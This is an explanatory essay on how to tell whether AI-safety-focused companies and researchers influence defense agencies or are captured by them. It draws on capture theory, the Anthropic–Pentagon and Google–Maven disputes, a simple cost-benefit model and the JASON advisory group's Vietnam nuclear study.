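# Working with powerful institutions: when safety-focused actors shape them and when they are captured

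## What counts as shaping an institution and what counts as being captured

People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, argue about working with powerful institutions in order to change them, most sharply when the institution is a military. Some AI companies and researchers whose stated aim is safety sell to defense agencies, advise them or take posts in them because they believe insiders can influence how an agency uses the technology. Critics reply that the agency changes such people more than they change the agency. Both sides can cite a long record outside AI, including scientists who advised governments on weapons and bank regulators who came to think like bankers.

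Safety-focused actors usually have to decide whether to work with a powerful institution when it asks for their help. A defense agency might ask to use a large AI model to sift intelligence reports, when the company that builds it has warned since its founding that such models could become dangerous. The agency might also offer a seat on an advisory board to a university researcher who studies how AI systems fail. If they refuse, the agency will look for someone else, perhaps someone who worries less. If they accept, they gain money or standing, and new colleagues whose good opinion will start to matter to them. The dispute can be entirely about the terms, as it was in 2026 between the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025) and the AI company Anthropic.

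Judging such a choice requires knowing whether the agency or the company changed. This is hard, partly because people use words like "influence" and "capture" loosely.

### Four ways of engaging

Engagement means any ongoing cooperation with an institution that an actor undertakes partly to change the institution's conduct. The actor may have other motives too. For example, a company may also want the revenue.

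A company that sells to an agency can write conditions into the contract, but it may come to depend on the agency as a customer. An adviser offers judgement but has no control over what officials do with it, and secrecy rules may keep the adviser from publishing what they learned. Someone who takes a post inside the institution shares in its decisions but has to answer to a boss. People can negotiate the terms of a contract, code of conduct or statute without supplying anything, though officials tend to listen most to those who have something they need. Many relationships mix these forms. For example, a supplier's lawyers may negotiate terms while its engineers work beside the agency's staff and advise them.

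Joining an institution attracts the most suspicion of capture, but history gives some reason to be slow to suspect it. In December 1967 the *Washington Post* printed a photograph of Mary Eastwood picketing the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that deals with job discrimination. The Commission had allowed job advertisements under separate headings for men and women. The caption didn't mention that Eastwood worked for the government. Banaszak's *The Women's Movement Inside and Outside the State* shows that many of the people who planned the picket did too, at the Departments of Justice and Labor, the Navy and the CIA. Some helped organize the protest but stayed off the picket line because they feared their supervisors.

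Banaszak, who interviewed forty feminist insiders, argues that people are outsiders to the degree that an institution excludes them, regardless of where they work or what tactics they use. A government salary is therefore poor evidence that someone has changed sides. Banaszak also distinguishes activists in office from allies in office. Activists share at least some of the movement's goals and pass on information more freely, while allies help when it serves their own interests. So a friendly official may be less reliable than a reformer hopes.

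### Access, influence and co-optation

An actor has access when it is admitted to the places where people make or prepare decisions. It has influence when the institution decides differently than it would have without the actor. An actor can easily have one without the other. An adviser can brief generals every month for ten years without changing anything, while an outsider can change a great deal with one lawsuit. Access leaves visible traces, such as titles, badges and photographs, but influence mostly does not, so people who want to show that engagement is working tend to count meetings. The sociologist William Gamson, who studied American protest groups, avoided this problem by scoring whether an opponent accepted a group separately from what the group gained.

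A company can also influence an agency in the opposite way to what it intended. A company that hopes to make an agency more careful may supply a model so useful that the agency does more of what worried the company.

The standard definition of co-optation comes from the sociologist Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). An organization co-opts when it absorbs new elements into its leadership or policy-making structure to avert threats to its stability or existence. Selznick added that the organization may share real power this way, or only the responsibility for power and the appearance of it. The definition covers the organization's motive and method, but not what happens to either party afterwards.

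Congress chartered the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 as a federally owned corporation to build electric power and navigation works in a poor river basin in the American South, with farming and conservation aims as well. *Leading Amidst Competing Technical and Institutional Demands* (Besharov and Khurana, 2012) summarizes the bargain that Selznick uncovered. The TVA chose to run its agricultural program through local agencies. This won it powerful local and national allies and kept it alive long enough to develop its core work in electric power. It also led the TVA to defend the interests of one fairly prosperous group of farmers and to oppose conservation policies that were part of its original purpose.

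The TVA absorbed the local interests and was changed by them in the same bargain. The power program survived, but conservation lost. Asking only whether the bargain "worked" would obscure that difference.

In one respect, a safety-focused AI company looks more like the TVA than like the farm interests, even though it is the newcomer that a large agency brings in. Like the TVA, it is young, has ideals written into its founding documents, and needs strong allies to last. Selznick found that an organization in that position can secure its survival by giving its new allies a say over some of its purposes.

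Selznick based his argument on one agency, the TVA. A later statistical study, *Desperately Seeking Selznick*, used performance data from 500 organizations over five years, and its results support the idea that an organization's partners can lead it to favor its better-off clients. These results make the TVA look less like an exception, but they don't show how often partners have this effect on a defense agency or an AI company. The study also acknowledges that networks of partners can greatly benefit an organization.

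A narrower definition than Selznick's is more useful for judging reformers. An institution co-opts a challenger when it absorbs the challenger by giving it access or status, but does not change its own conduct in the direction the challenger wanted. By this definition, the valley's farm interests were not co-opted, because they gained access and also got what they wanted.

Honest compromise can look much like capture, since the challenger stops objecting in both cases. The difference is what the challenger gets in return. Suppose a company drops its objection to supplying logistics software in exchange for a binding rule that a person must approve every strike. It has traded one aim for another, which is a compromise even if the terms are poor. If the company instead gets a quarterly meeting with the deputy secretary, it has gained only access.

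### Regulatory capture and the burden of proof

"Capture" has a more precise meaning in the study of regulation. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define it as a result or process in which regulation repeatedly ends up serving the firms it covers instead of the public, because those firms set out to bend it and acted to do so. They object to the habit of blaming every regulatory failure on capture, and they focus mostly on what someone alleging it must prove.

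It is not enough, on their account, that an industry gained. Every regulation moves money around, so a researcher who goes looking for winners will always find some. Nor is motive enough, since nearly every firm has a motive to bend its regulator. Carpenter and Moss want an accuser to do the following:

- give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn;
- show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's;
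- show that the industry acted, on purpose and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Few accusations of capture meet that standard. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney, soon to be attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal regulator of railroads. Olney predicted that as the Commission grew older, it would be more and more inclined to "take the business and railroad view of things". Scholars and senators have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the matter expected. An internal memo in which an official predicts that a contract will win over an AI company would have the same weakness. The best-supported case in the country is probably the Civil Aeronautics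 Board, the defunct agency that controlled entry into American air travel. Even that case falls short in their view, because it is still hard to prove that the airlines themselves helped cause the outcome.

They admit that such a high standard will miss some real cases of capture, but they accept this because they think false diagnoses are far more common.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when special interests reduce the benefit of regulation but the public is still better off than with no regulation, and strong when the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or entirely replaced. The same distinction applies well to people who work inside institutions. An adviser whose judgement has been slightly compromised may still do more good by staying than by leaving, so evidence of some capture is not by itself a reason to resign.

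In arguments about AI, people use "capture" to describe influence in two directions. Some complain that AI companies capture government by lobbying for rules that suit them or for no rules. This is regulatory capture in the original sense, and Carpenter and Moss call it "corrosive capture" when firms weaken rules instead of building them up. Others complain that government captures the companies, as when a safety-focused firm takes defense work and comes to serve the agency's aims instead of its own. This is capture of the actor, and the term applies only by analogy.

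The analogy with regulatory capture is imperfect in two ways. First, we can judge a regulator against its legal mandate. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests reading the public interest from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. A company's nearest equivalents are its founding documents and its published rules on how customers may use its models, which are less firm because the company can rewrite them. Second, a defense agency in a democracy answers to an elected government, so its officials can fairly say that the system is working as it should when a private firm goes along with lawful public policy. To call the firm captured is to say whose aims it now serves, but critics of engagement sometimes write as if that also settled whose aims are better.

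### Capture, persuasion and drift

Sometimes people adopt an institution's view because the institution is right. A useful definition of capture has to exclude those cases, and nobody has found an easy way to do that.

A credit card lawsuit shows how hard it can be to tell shaping from capture. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over late fees that California law did not allow. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main federal regulator of national banks, proposed a regulation that classed late fees as "interest". Under federal law, this meant the fees were subject only to the rules of South Dakota, where Citibank had placed its card business. Twenty-five states backed Smiley and fifteen backed the bank. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Citibank won.

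The regulator's decision to spare banks fifty different sets of fee rules looks like capture, but Kwak (2014), who recounts it in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, does not call capture proven. One can argue that the decision makes credit cheaper for everyone, and the regulator may simply have read the statute that way. Many such decisions looked terrible after the financial crisis that began in 2007, but a bad outcome does not prove that a decision was bad given what people knew at the time.

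Kwak's answer is a further category, cultural capture, in which industry gets its way through shared and mostly unspoken understandings about the world, without needing bribes or job offers. Kwak argues that regulators more readily adopt a position when it comes from people they see as their own kind, people of higher status, or people in their social circle. In an earlier blog post, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, Kwak (2013) wrote that the hard part had been telling this apart from "plain old ideology", meaning officials who decide according to their honest view of the world. Kwak concedes in the later chapter that in most cases nobody can prove that cultural capture decided the outcome, because social pressure works best when the beliefs it promotes also have respectable arguments behind them.

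Still, those mechanisms suggest a rough check. If a good reason changed someone's mind, it should have had some force no matter who gave it. A researcher has reason to worry if they dismissed an argument when a stranger made it in a journal, then found it compelling a year later when a general made it over dinner. They also have reason to worry if they can no longer state the old objection in a form its defenders would accept.

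Carpenter and Moss hold cultural capture to the same standard as every other kind. They count a change in the climate of opinion as capture only if it harms the public and firms deliberately brought it about for private gain. Kwak accepts that cultural capture will not always meet that definition but thinks it deserves attention anyway. Which view to follow probably depends on what the finding is for. Someone who publicly accuses a company or an agency of capture should meet something like the Carpenter and Moss standard. Someone deciding whether to join a board should not wait for proof of intent, because their judgement may be swayed even if nobody planned it.

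Drift is a gradual shift in an actor's aims or rules toward those of the institution it works with. Nobody has to plan it, and no single step looks like a surrender. Besharov and Khurana, drawing on Selznick, warn that well-meaning leaders often miss how a "merely" procedural choice, such as whom to work through, will affect their organization's values. Selznick also saw that an organization can become an end in itself, so that whatever helps it survive begins to look like part of the mission.

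Learning is easy to mistake for drift. A company that relaxes a rule because two years of use showed that the rule prevented nothing is learning from experience. Suspicion is more reasonable when all the revisions move toward what the customer wanted, regardless of the evidence at the time.

### Who moved?

All these distinctions depend on a comparison that starts with a record of each party's position before and after the engagement. Written records are much more reliable than memory, because people whose views have shifted often believe they held the new view all along. An agency's record includes its directives, contracts, budgets and how its units actually use the technology. A company's record includes its usage rules, the contracts it has turned down and what it lets its staff say in public.

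We also need to estimate what would have happened without the engagement. Nobody can observe this, but other evidence can partly substitute. An agency's drafts from before the talks show where it was already heading, and its contracts with other suppliers show what it grants to everyone. If another firm would have done the same work on the same terms, refusing would have changed little, and perhaps accepting changed little too. Changes in the actor need the same scrutiny. A company that loosened its rules after taking defense money might have loosened them anyway because its competitors did. Comparing it with companies that have no defense customers is one way to check.

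One can then ask whose position changed, by how much and on which issue. The change may be in the agency's position, the actor's or both. Quite often neither has changed, and the engagement only gave the actor access. Some invented cases show how the comparison works.

A company called Alder sells an agency a model that summarizes drone footage. Before the contract, the agency's draft directive let operators act on a summary without watching the footage, which Alder's published rules forbade. In trials, Alder's engineers show that the summaries sometimes leave out civilians. The final directive requires operators to watch the footage and binds every supplier. Alder's rules did not change, and two competitors had offered similar models without this condition. The dated drafts make another explanation for the agency's change unlikely, so this counts as influence, even if Alder made a fortune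 from the contract.

A researcher who has written several papers against letting AI systems choose targets joins an agency's advisory board. Four years later the agency is running the same targeting program, on the schedule its budget set before the researcher arrived. The researcher has published no criticism since the second year and now calls the old papers naive. This fits co-optation, because the researcher's position changed while the agency's program did not. The researcher may have had a good reason to change, though, if the agency shared secret test results in which the system made fewer mistakes than human crews. Outsiders could not check those results, so the researcher would have to say at least what kind of evidence it was and what would reverse the conclusion. If the researcher can point to no evidence at all, cultural capture becomes the more likely explanation.

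Another company, Birch, forbids all weapons work, and the agency wants Birch's model with no restrictions. After eighteen months of talks, Birch permits missile defense, and the agency accepts a clause requiring a person to authorize any use of force. Both sides seem to have compromised, but they may have had other reasons to accept these terms. The agency already had an internal policy in similar words, a new administration took office halfway through the talks, and Birch's largest investor had been pressing for defense revenue before they began. If the internal policy would have stayed in place anyway, the agency gave up nothing, and Birch dropped its ban in return for a rule the agency already followed. If the new administration was about to drop the policy, the clause may have preserved it. Birch might also have abandoned its ban to please the investor, without any pressure from the agency.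 The agency's other contracts from the same months would help, because if they lack the clause, Birch probably won it. If there are no other contracts, outsiders can't tell yet and may have to wait until the agency wants to do something the clause forbids.

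## The argument for working with defense agencies, premise by premise

Few people state the whole argument for working with a defense agency at once. Company statements give some of it and online discussions give other parts, so supporters and critics often argue about different steps. Put together, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The military will use advanced AI whether or not safety-focused actors help it.
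2. If careful suppliers refuse, less careful ones will take their place.
3. Working with the agency gives an actor access to the people who make decisions.
4. Access gives the actor influence over those decisions.
5. The changes it wins will last.
6. The actor will keep its own aims while it works there.
7. So working with the agency does more good than refusing.

If the military would have had the technology anyway, an actor adds little harm by taking part. That doesn't show that taking part does any good, so the argument also requires access, influence and lasting change. The actor must also keep its own aims, because an actor that has come to share the agency's aims may use its influence to further them. Even if premises 1 to 6 are all true, the conclusion follows only if the good outweighs the harm.

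### Supporters and critics

Anthropic's stated reasons only partly match this argument. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, the company's chief executive writes of the "existential importance of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies" (Amodei, 2026). He lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the military's uses of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The company refuses two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Since Amodei regards a well-equipped American military as good, Anthropic doesn't need to argue that someone else would have supplied it.

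OpenAI also thinks the military needs strong AI, but its argument relies more on access and influence. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) calls for "real and deep collaboration between the government and the AI labs". OpenAI engineers with security clearances would help the government use the models, with the company's safety researchers involved, and OpenAI would join a Pentagon working group with other AI developers. OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has made much the same claim as premise 2. According to *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026), he told employees that at least one rival, probably Elon Musk's xAI, would in effect tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want."

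Some people who worry about AI risk and have no commercial interest in the matter also favor military involvement. One commenter on an AI risk forum guessed that more military involvement would be good on balance, because officials who had read the technical literature could work out in advance when an advanced system needs regulation. Another commenter feared an AI that faithfully served a government as much as one that nobody controlled.

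Critics reject different premises of the argument. Opinio Juris' *(Ir-)Responsible by Design?* (2026) argues that the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon sets too low an ethical standard. It contends that people who work with an AI system that seems to know more than they do tend to stop exercising moral judgement, so language models should not be used in targeting decisions at all for the foreseeable future. If that is right, an insider who secures a rule requiring human approval of each strike has achieved very little.

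*Why I Left Google DeepMind* gives a reason to doubt that access brings influence. Turner, a research scientist at Google's AI laboratory, tried from inside to stop the company's 2026 Pentagon deal. Turner took the case to senior colleagues and drafted a framework of red lines for government contracts, but Google signed anyway. Although Turner was trying to influence Google rather than the Pentagon, an employee who cannot influence their own company is unlikely to influence its customer.

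Sofia Liguori, an engineer at the same laboratory, resigned in October 2026. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that Liguori could not keep working for a company that was going to help kill people. Someone with that view could accept that another engineer will fill the job and still think it is wrong to do the work.

### Would the military use AI anyway?

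In its broad form, this premise is hard to dispute. The Pentagon's best-known AI program, Project Maven, began in April 2017 as an effort to pick out objects in drone video. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews journalist Katrina Manson's history of the program, which is based on hundreds of interviews. Every branch of the US armed forces now uses Maven, and NATO bought its own version in 2025. The Pentagon's latest budget request includes $58.5 billion for AI-enabled command and control and another $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems. One general who had expanded Maven told Manson that America's adversaries would make the choice for it.

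It is much less certain whether the military will use a given system in a given year. Maven's team got its first algorithms to Somalia by the end of 2017, but the special operators there found them useless and disconnected them. Even after the software began to help a little, more than half of its detections were wrong. At that stage, the program could easily have moved more slowly or had a narrower purpose.

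Suppliers usually face a narrow choice, such as whether to provide one army with a language model that will propose targets next spring. Armies will use AI in general, but that is weak evidence about whether this army will have such a model by then. A company that treats the first as settling the second ignores its own influence on the outcome.

### Who replaced Google on Project Maven

Google's withdrawal from Maven is the standard test of whether refusing defense work achieves anything. Google had worked on the project quietly, through the contractor ECS Federal. Its executives played the contract down as a $9 million job, but The Intercept (2018) found that the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. The Intercept (2019) reported that other technology giants had also wanted the job. When the news broke in March 2018, several employees resigned and thousands signed a petition.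 By June Google had announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

Other companies did take on the work after Google's refusal, but the Pentagon also kept using Google's software. Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ran out in 2019. Maven's team then continued to use them, with another company maintaining them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped its Maven work.

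Several of the supposed replacements were already involved in Maven. Microsoft had helped with the project from early on. Palantir, a data-analysis company, began building a platform to display Maven's results in 2018, while Google was still under contract. Anduril, the defense company of the virtual-reality entrepreneur Palmer Luckey, won a Maven contract that year, according to Engadget's *Palmer Luckey's firm wins Pentagon drone AI contract* (2019).

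In *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, Poulson (2023) found from contract records that Amazon and Microsoft received at least $50 million for Maven work. Palantir had a $91.2 million contract from September 2020 to November 2022, and in 2023 the Pentagon named it the only suitable supplier of the Maven targeting tool. Poulson doubts that Palantir and Anduril "took over" from Google, because the records don't show what Amazon and Microsoft went on to do.

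Premise 2 also requires the replacements to be less careful than Google. That is plausible for Palantir, whose co-founder Peter Thiel had described Google's withdrawal as close to treason (The Next Web, 2019). It is much less clear for Microsoft and Amazon. It is also unclear how careful Google had been, since it published its principles only after the protest.

Accounts differ on how much the withdrawal delayed the military. Wildeford, in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, writes that the damage was "real and lasting", that analysts were left without the tools they had expected, and that programs had to start over. A member of the Maven team went further and blamed Google's resistance for the deaths of ten Afghan civilians in a US drone strike during the withdrawal from Kabul. Maven played no part in that strike, but the team member believed its software would have prevented the mistake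 if the military had put it on drones sooner.

Kraus's account suggests that analysts did not lose their tools in 2018. Maven reached more than 60 sites that year, and Google's algorithms kept running long afterward. The claim about Kabul is even weaker, because it comes from someone with a stake in the program and nobody can know what the software would have identified that day. Still, losing Google's engineers probably slowed some of the work.

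Supporters of military work sometimes make these complaints while also claiming that refusing is futile, but each claim weakens the other. If losing Google led to deaths, then Google was hard to replace and its refusal mattered a great deal. Its refusal can't have caused much delay if others replaced it at once.

Others probably replaced Google, but not immediately. Replacement was also slow when the Pentagon broke with Anthropic in 2026. Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that Claude was then the only AI model on a number of classified systems. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours, but the military did not say that it had stopped using Anthropic's products until September. So even when "someone else would do it" is correct, the replacement can sign a contract months before it takes over the work.

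### What the protest won, and how Google came back

The 2018 protest changed Google more than it changed the Pentagon. The employees got Google to end the contract and make a written promise, and Google also dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract reportedly worth $10 billion. The Center for Public Integrity described the Pentagon as "reeling" and struggling to work out how to win over Silicon Valley, but Maven kept growing.

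The promise lasted less than seven years. Poulson reported that by 2023 Google had a small contract to sell AI for processing aerial imagery to the Pentagon and the Army National Guard. In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its public principles. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", the kind of clause the Pentagon had demanded from AI suppliers since January. On May 1 the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

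Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, compares the two episodes. In 2026 close to 600 employees, and later about a thousand, signed an open letter against the deal. Management told staff that it worked with the military "proudly". Under the agreement, Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording puts no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at LawAI, read the terms as requiring Google to remove any technical safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful.

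Former and current employees gave Nolan several reasons why the second protest failed. Layoffs had made staff easier to ignore. After 2018 Google had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organize. Many employees didn't know about the deal. In 2026 Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms, whereas in 2018 its managers could only guess that the Pentagon would find another supplier.

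Google's record doesn't fully support either side. Critics of engagement can argue that Google was right to refuse in 2018 and that its managers later betrayed that decision. But keeping its distance from weapons work for years did not protect Google's aims, because it still moved its rules toward what the Pentagon wanted, perhaps because its competitors were doing the same. Supporters of engagement can't take much from the case either, because Google had not joined Maven to reform anything. The case offers evidence about whether others will replace a supplier, but hardly any about whether an insider gains influence.

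### An example in numbers

Some invented numbers show how the premises fit together. Suppose a company is deciding whether to supply an agency with an AI model, and measures all good and harm in the same made-up units. The net value of supplying the model in year t, compared with refusing, is:

b(1 − d)^t − (1 − r)H − g

Here b is the initial yearly benefit of the company's influence. The drift rate, d, is the share of that benefit lost each year as the company's aims move toward the agency's or the agency undoes what the company won. H is the yearly harm from supplying a capability the agency would otherwise lack, and r is the chance that someone else would have supplied it. The company is responsible only for the harm its refusal would have prevented, so H is multiplied by 1 − r. The last term, g, is the yearly harm from lost credibility, for instance with the public or researchers who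 no longer trust the company's warnings.

Let b = 10, d = 0.2, H = 20 and g = 2, and count the first year as t = 0. If the chance of replacement is 0.8, the company's share of the harm is (1 − 0.8) × 20 = 4 units a year, and if the chance is 0.5, its share is 10 units a year.

| Year (t) | Benefit of influence | Net value if r = 0.8 | Net value if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | +4 | −2 |
| 1 | 8 | +2 | −4 |
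| 2 | 6.4 | +0.4 | −5.6 |
| 3 | 5.12 | −0.88 | −6.88 |

With r = 0.8, the company does some good for three years and should then leave. If it stays, it will have done more harm than good by the end of the seventh year. The first year breaks even at r = 0.6, so with r = 0.5 the company should never start. If it believes r is 0.8 when it is really 0.5, it does harm from the first day while thinking it is helping. A company that wants the revenue has a motive to overestimate r.

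The formula treats b and r as separate, but in practice they are often linked. An agency listens to a supplier partly because the supplier would be hard to replace. Altman told OpenAI's staff that having the best models would hopefully keep the government willing to tolerate the company's safety systems. The rival who will do whatever the government wants therefore gives a safety-focused company a reason to stay, but also limits what it can achieve by staying.

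Suppose that all of the company's influence comes from being hard to replace, so that b = 50(1 − r). This gives the same 10 units at r = 0.8. At r = 0.5 it gives 25, which changes the first year's value from −2 to 25 − 10 − 2 = +13. Most real cases probably fall between these two versions, because an adviser with good arguments may keep some influence even when the agency could easily replace them.

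Drift can also do more harm than the formula allows. In the formula, the benefit shrinks each year but never falls below zero, whereas a company that has adopted the agency's aims might use its influence to weaken the rules it set out to defend. The company would also judge its own results poorly, because it would measure them by its new aims.

The company's choice can also change what others do. Suppliers may all work with the agency because each correctly expects the others to step in if it refuses, even if none would have wanted to go first. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees tried to break this pattern in 2026 with an open letter backing Anthropic's position. The formula sets the value of refusal at zero, so it leaves out the benefit of making the next company's refusal easier or moving a legislature to act.

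Finally, people disagree about H. If AI helps soldiers avoid killing civilians, as Maven's defenders believe, H may be negative, and supplying the model is worthwhile even if it brings no influence. Someone who shares Liguori's objection would reject the calculation, because it allows a large enough benefit to justify helping to kill people.

### Who should set the terms of war?

The legitimacy objection is that if engagement works as well as its supporters hope, a private company that no voter chose will have changed how a democracy's armed forces operate. Unlike most criticisms of engagement, this one gets stronger as the company's influence grows.

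According to Lawfare, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, called Anthropic's position "undemocratic" and said that the department would not let any one company add policies beyond what Congress had passed. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, backed the government in court against Anthropic. Writing for the institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company cannot embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Thayer adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology puts operations at risk even if it intends no sabotage.

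The objection also has force for people who dislike how the Pentagon acted. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, calls the threats against Anthropic disproportionate, but points out that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military a fighter jet and then decide which missions it could fly. Rozenshtein also asks readers to imagine a later administration whose AI supplier refuses to support civil rights enforcement, a restriction that people who like Anthropic's conditions might oppose.

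One reply is that a company may choose its customers. Rozenshtein and Thayer both accept this, and Thayer adds that a company may criticize the government. The dispute is over whether a company may set conditions when it does supply the government. The legitimacy objection therefore counts more heavily against working from inside than against refusing, which is a problem for people who see engagement as the more cooperative choice.

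Anthropic answers that its conditions leave military decisions to the military. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the company says that its two exceptions concern "high-level usage areas" and that no private company should take part in operational decisions. Its earlier contracts had never included the two excepted uses, so the Pentagon had once accepted their exclusion.

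Someone still has to decide what a general condition covers. The America First Policy Institute's *In Claude We Trust?* argues that Anthropic's prohibitions are so vague that they could give the company authority over defense. Tillipman sees the opposite problem in OpenAI's contract, where the limits refer to laws and policies that the Pentagon interprets. A company with the final say over what a limit means has something like the veto that Thayer describes, but the limit may not restrain the Pentagon much if the Pentagon has the final say.

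The fighter-jet comparison works better against Anthropic's refusal to support mass domestic surveillance than against its refusal to power fully autonomous weapons. The company's main reason for the weapons refusal is that current models are not reliable enough. Manufacturers routinely give warnings like this about their products, and an engineer who says a jet can't safely fly in some conditions isn't usurping anyone's authority. The surveillance refusal rests mainly on a view about what a democracy should do to its citizens, which is much closer to the decisions voters and legislators expect to make.

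On surveillance, though, the strongest reply is that legislators have mostly not made the decision. Amodei points out that the government can lawfully buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can now assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Congress wrote the relevant laws before this was possible. On weapons, DefenseScoop (2026) notes that US policy relies mostly on Pentagon guidance calling for "appropriate levels of human judgment" rather than limits set by Congress. Where Congress has passed so little, Michael's appeal to its laws is less persuasive, and "all lawful uses" often means whatever the executive branch believes the law allows.

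This reply weakens the Pentagon's claim to speak for voters, but it doesn't give a company that claim. Rozenshtein concludes that Congress should set the rules, partly because one company's refusal cannot bind a government that can buy from someone else. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes several proposals on military AI that members of Congress put forward in 2026. A supplier that takes the legitimacy objection seriously could present its conditions as temporary and ask legislators to replace them, even with rules it would not have chosen.

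The objection is weakest against people who only advise, because they have no veto to abuse. But officials can ignore advice without consequence. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make autonomous weapons more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted by late February 2026.

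## What scientific advisers changed: the JASON group and others

Advisers are a good test of the premise that access gives influence, because they have little else to bargain with. The institution could do without their work in the short term, and they have no vote on its decisions. American physicists have had about as much access to a military as civilians can get. Some of them had built the atomic bomb, and from the late 1940s generals and presidents asked for their help on subjects ranging from submarine warfare to nuclear strategy.

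### How JASON works

JASON is a group of scientists, at first nearly all physicists, that has advised the US government since 1960, mainly on defense. Members keep their university jobs and hold security clearances that let them work on secret problems. Officials brief them during the academic year, and in the summer they gather for about six weeks to study the problems they have picked. About half of their reports are unclassified. The Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports* lists studies of census privacy, the beaching of whales near naval sonar exercises and, in 2017, artificial intelligence.

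JASON's members have had unusual freedom to choose their questions. Seymour Deitchman, a defense analyst who worked with them in 1966, writes in *An Insider's Account* that the Pentagon paid for each summer's studies as a block and let JASON choose the topics. The group had to tell the Pentagon what it planned because it needed briefings, but Deitchman knew of no topic that officials rejected.

JASON also chooses its own new members, which makes it hard for an agency to fill the group with people who already agree with it. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, which had sponsored the group for decades, tried to add three members of its own choosing. JASON refused, DARPA ended its sponsorship, and another Pentagon office took over the contract. JASON's independence is still limited, because the government can withhold the clearance every member needs, and the group can't study a secret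 program that nobody will brief it on.

### Nuclear weapons in Vietnam

In the spring of 1966 the physicist Freeman Dyson heard a senior Pentagon official suggest that the United States could "toss in a nuke" now and then in Vietnam, so that the enemy would never know what to expect. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*, Dyson and three other JASON members were so appalled that they decided to study the idea. Nobody had ordered the study, although Deitchman thinks Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, probably welcomed it. Deitchman often heard officers say that "a few nukes" would close the mountain passes through which North Vietnam supplied its forces in the South.

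The four scientists spent a total of three working months on the question. In *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* (1967), Dyson, Gomer and colleagues considered only strikes on military targets. They asked what the weapons would achieve and what would happen if the enemy got some too.

Dyson and colleagues found few good targets for nuclear weapons. In the Army's war games, each nuclear strike killed or wounded about 100 enemy soldiers, but only because the games had large forces fighting in the open. Real guerrillas moved in small groups under trees. In one exercise, a search plane flew eight sorties over 35 military targets and found none of them. Nuclear blasts could block jungle trails by knocking down the forest, but "a tree can only be blown down once". They guessed that one man could clear ten feet of trail a day. At that rate, 50,000 men would clear about 95 miles a day,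 and many trails would reopen within a month or two. Replacing the existing bombing of supply lines with nuclear strikes would take about 3,000 weapons a year.

American forces, by contrast, were crowded into 14 bases that made excellent targets. If the Soviet Union or China supplied about 100 small nuclear weapons and guerrillas fired them all at once from the edges of the bases, the United States would no longer be able to fight in Vietnam. The scientists also warned of the political damage. Kucia, in *U.S. Scientists Studied, Rejected Nukes in Vietnam*, quotes their prediction that insurgents everywhere would try to get such weapons for themselves.

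Steven Weinberg, one of the four, explained in *What is JASON?* that they left ethics out on purpose, because raising it would have made their analysis look partial and officials would have felt just as able to make ethical judgements themselves. He says the analysis was honest, but admits that the conclusions were roughly what they had expected and that he would not have helped to write the report otherwise. This suggests that scientists who expect an unwelcome answer may not volunteer for a study, which would bias technical advice in a way that checking the calculations would not reveal.

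It is hard to tell whether the report changed anything. Deitchman returned to a Pentagon job that autumn, heard no more talk of using nuclear weapons in the war, and concluded that the study had worked. Gordon MacDonald, then an executive at the institute that administered JASON, said in 1998 that the report had greatly affected both McNamara and President Johnson. Weinberg never learned of any effect, or even whether anyone had seriously considered using nuclear weapons. Deitchman was at the meeting where McNamara discussed the summer's work with the scientists, and doesn't remember the nuclear study coming up. Harold Brown, who had been the Pentagon's head of research, didn't recall a briefing on it either, but he was leaving that post at about the time of the meeting.

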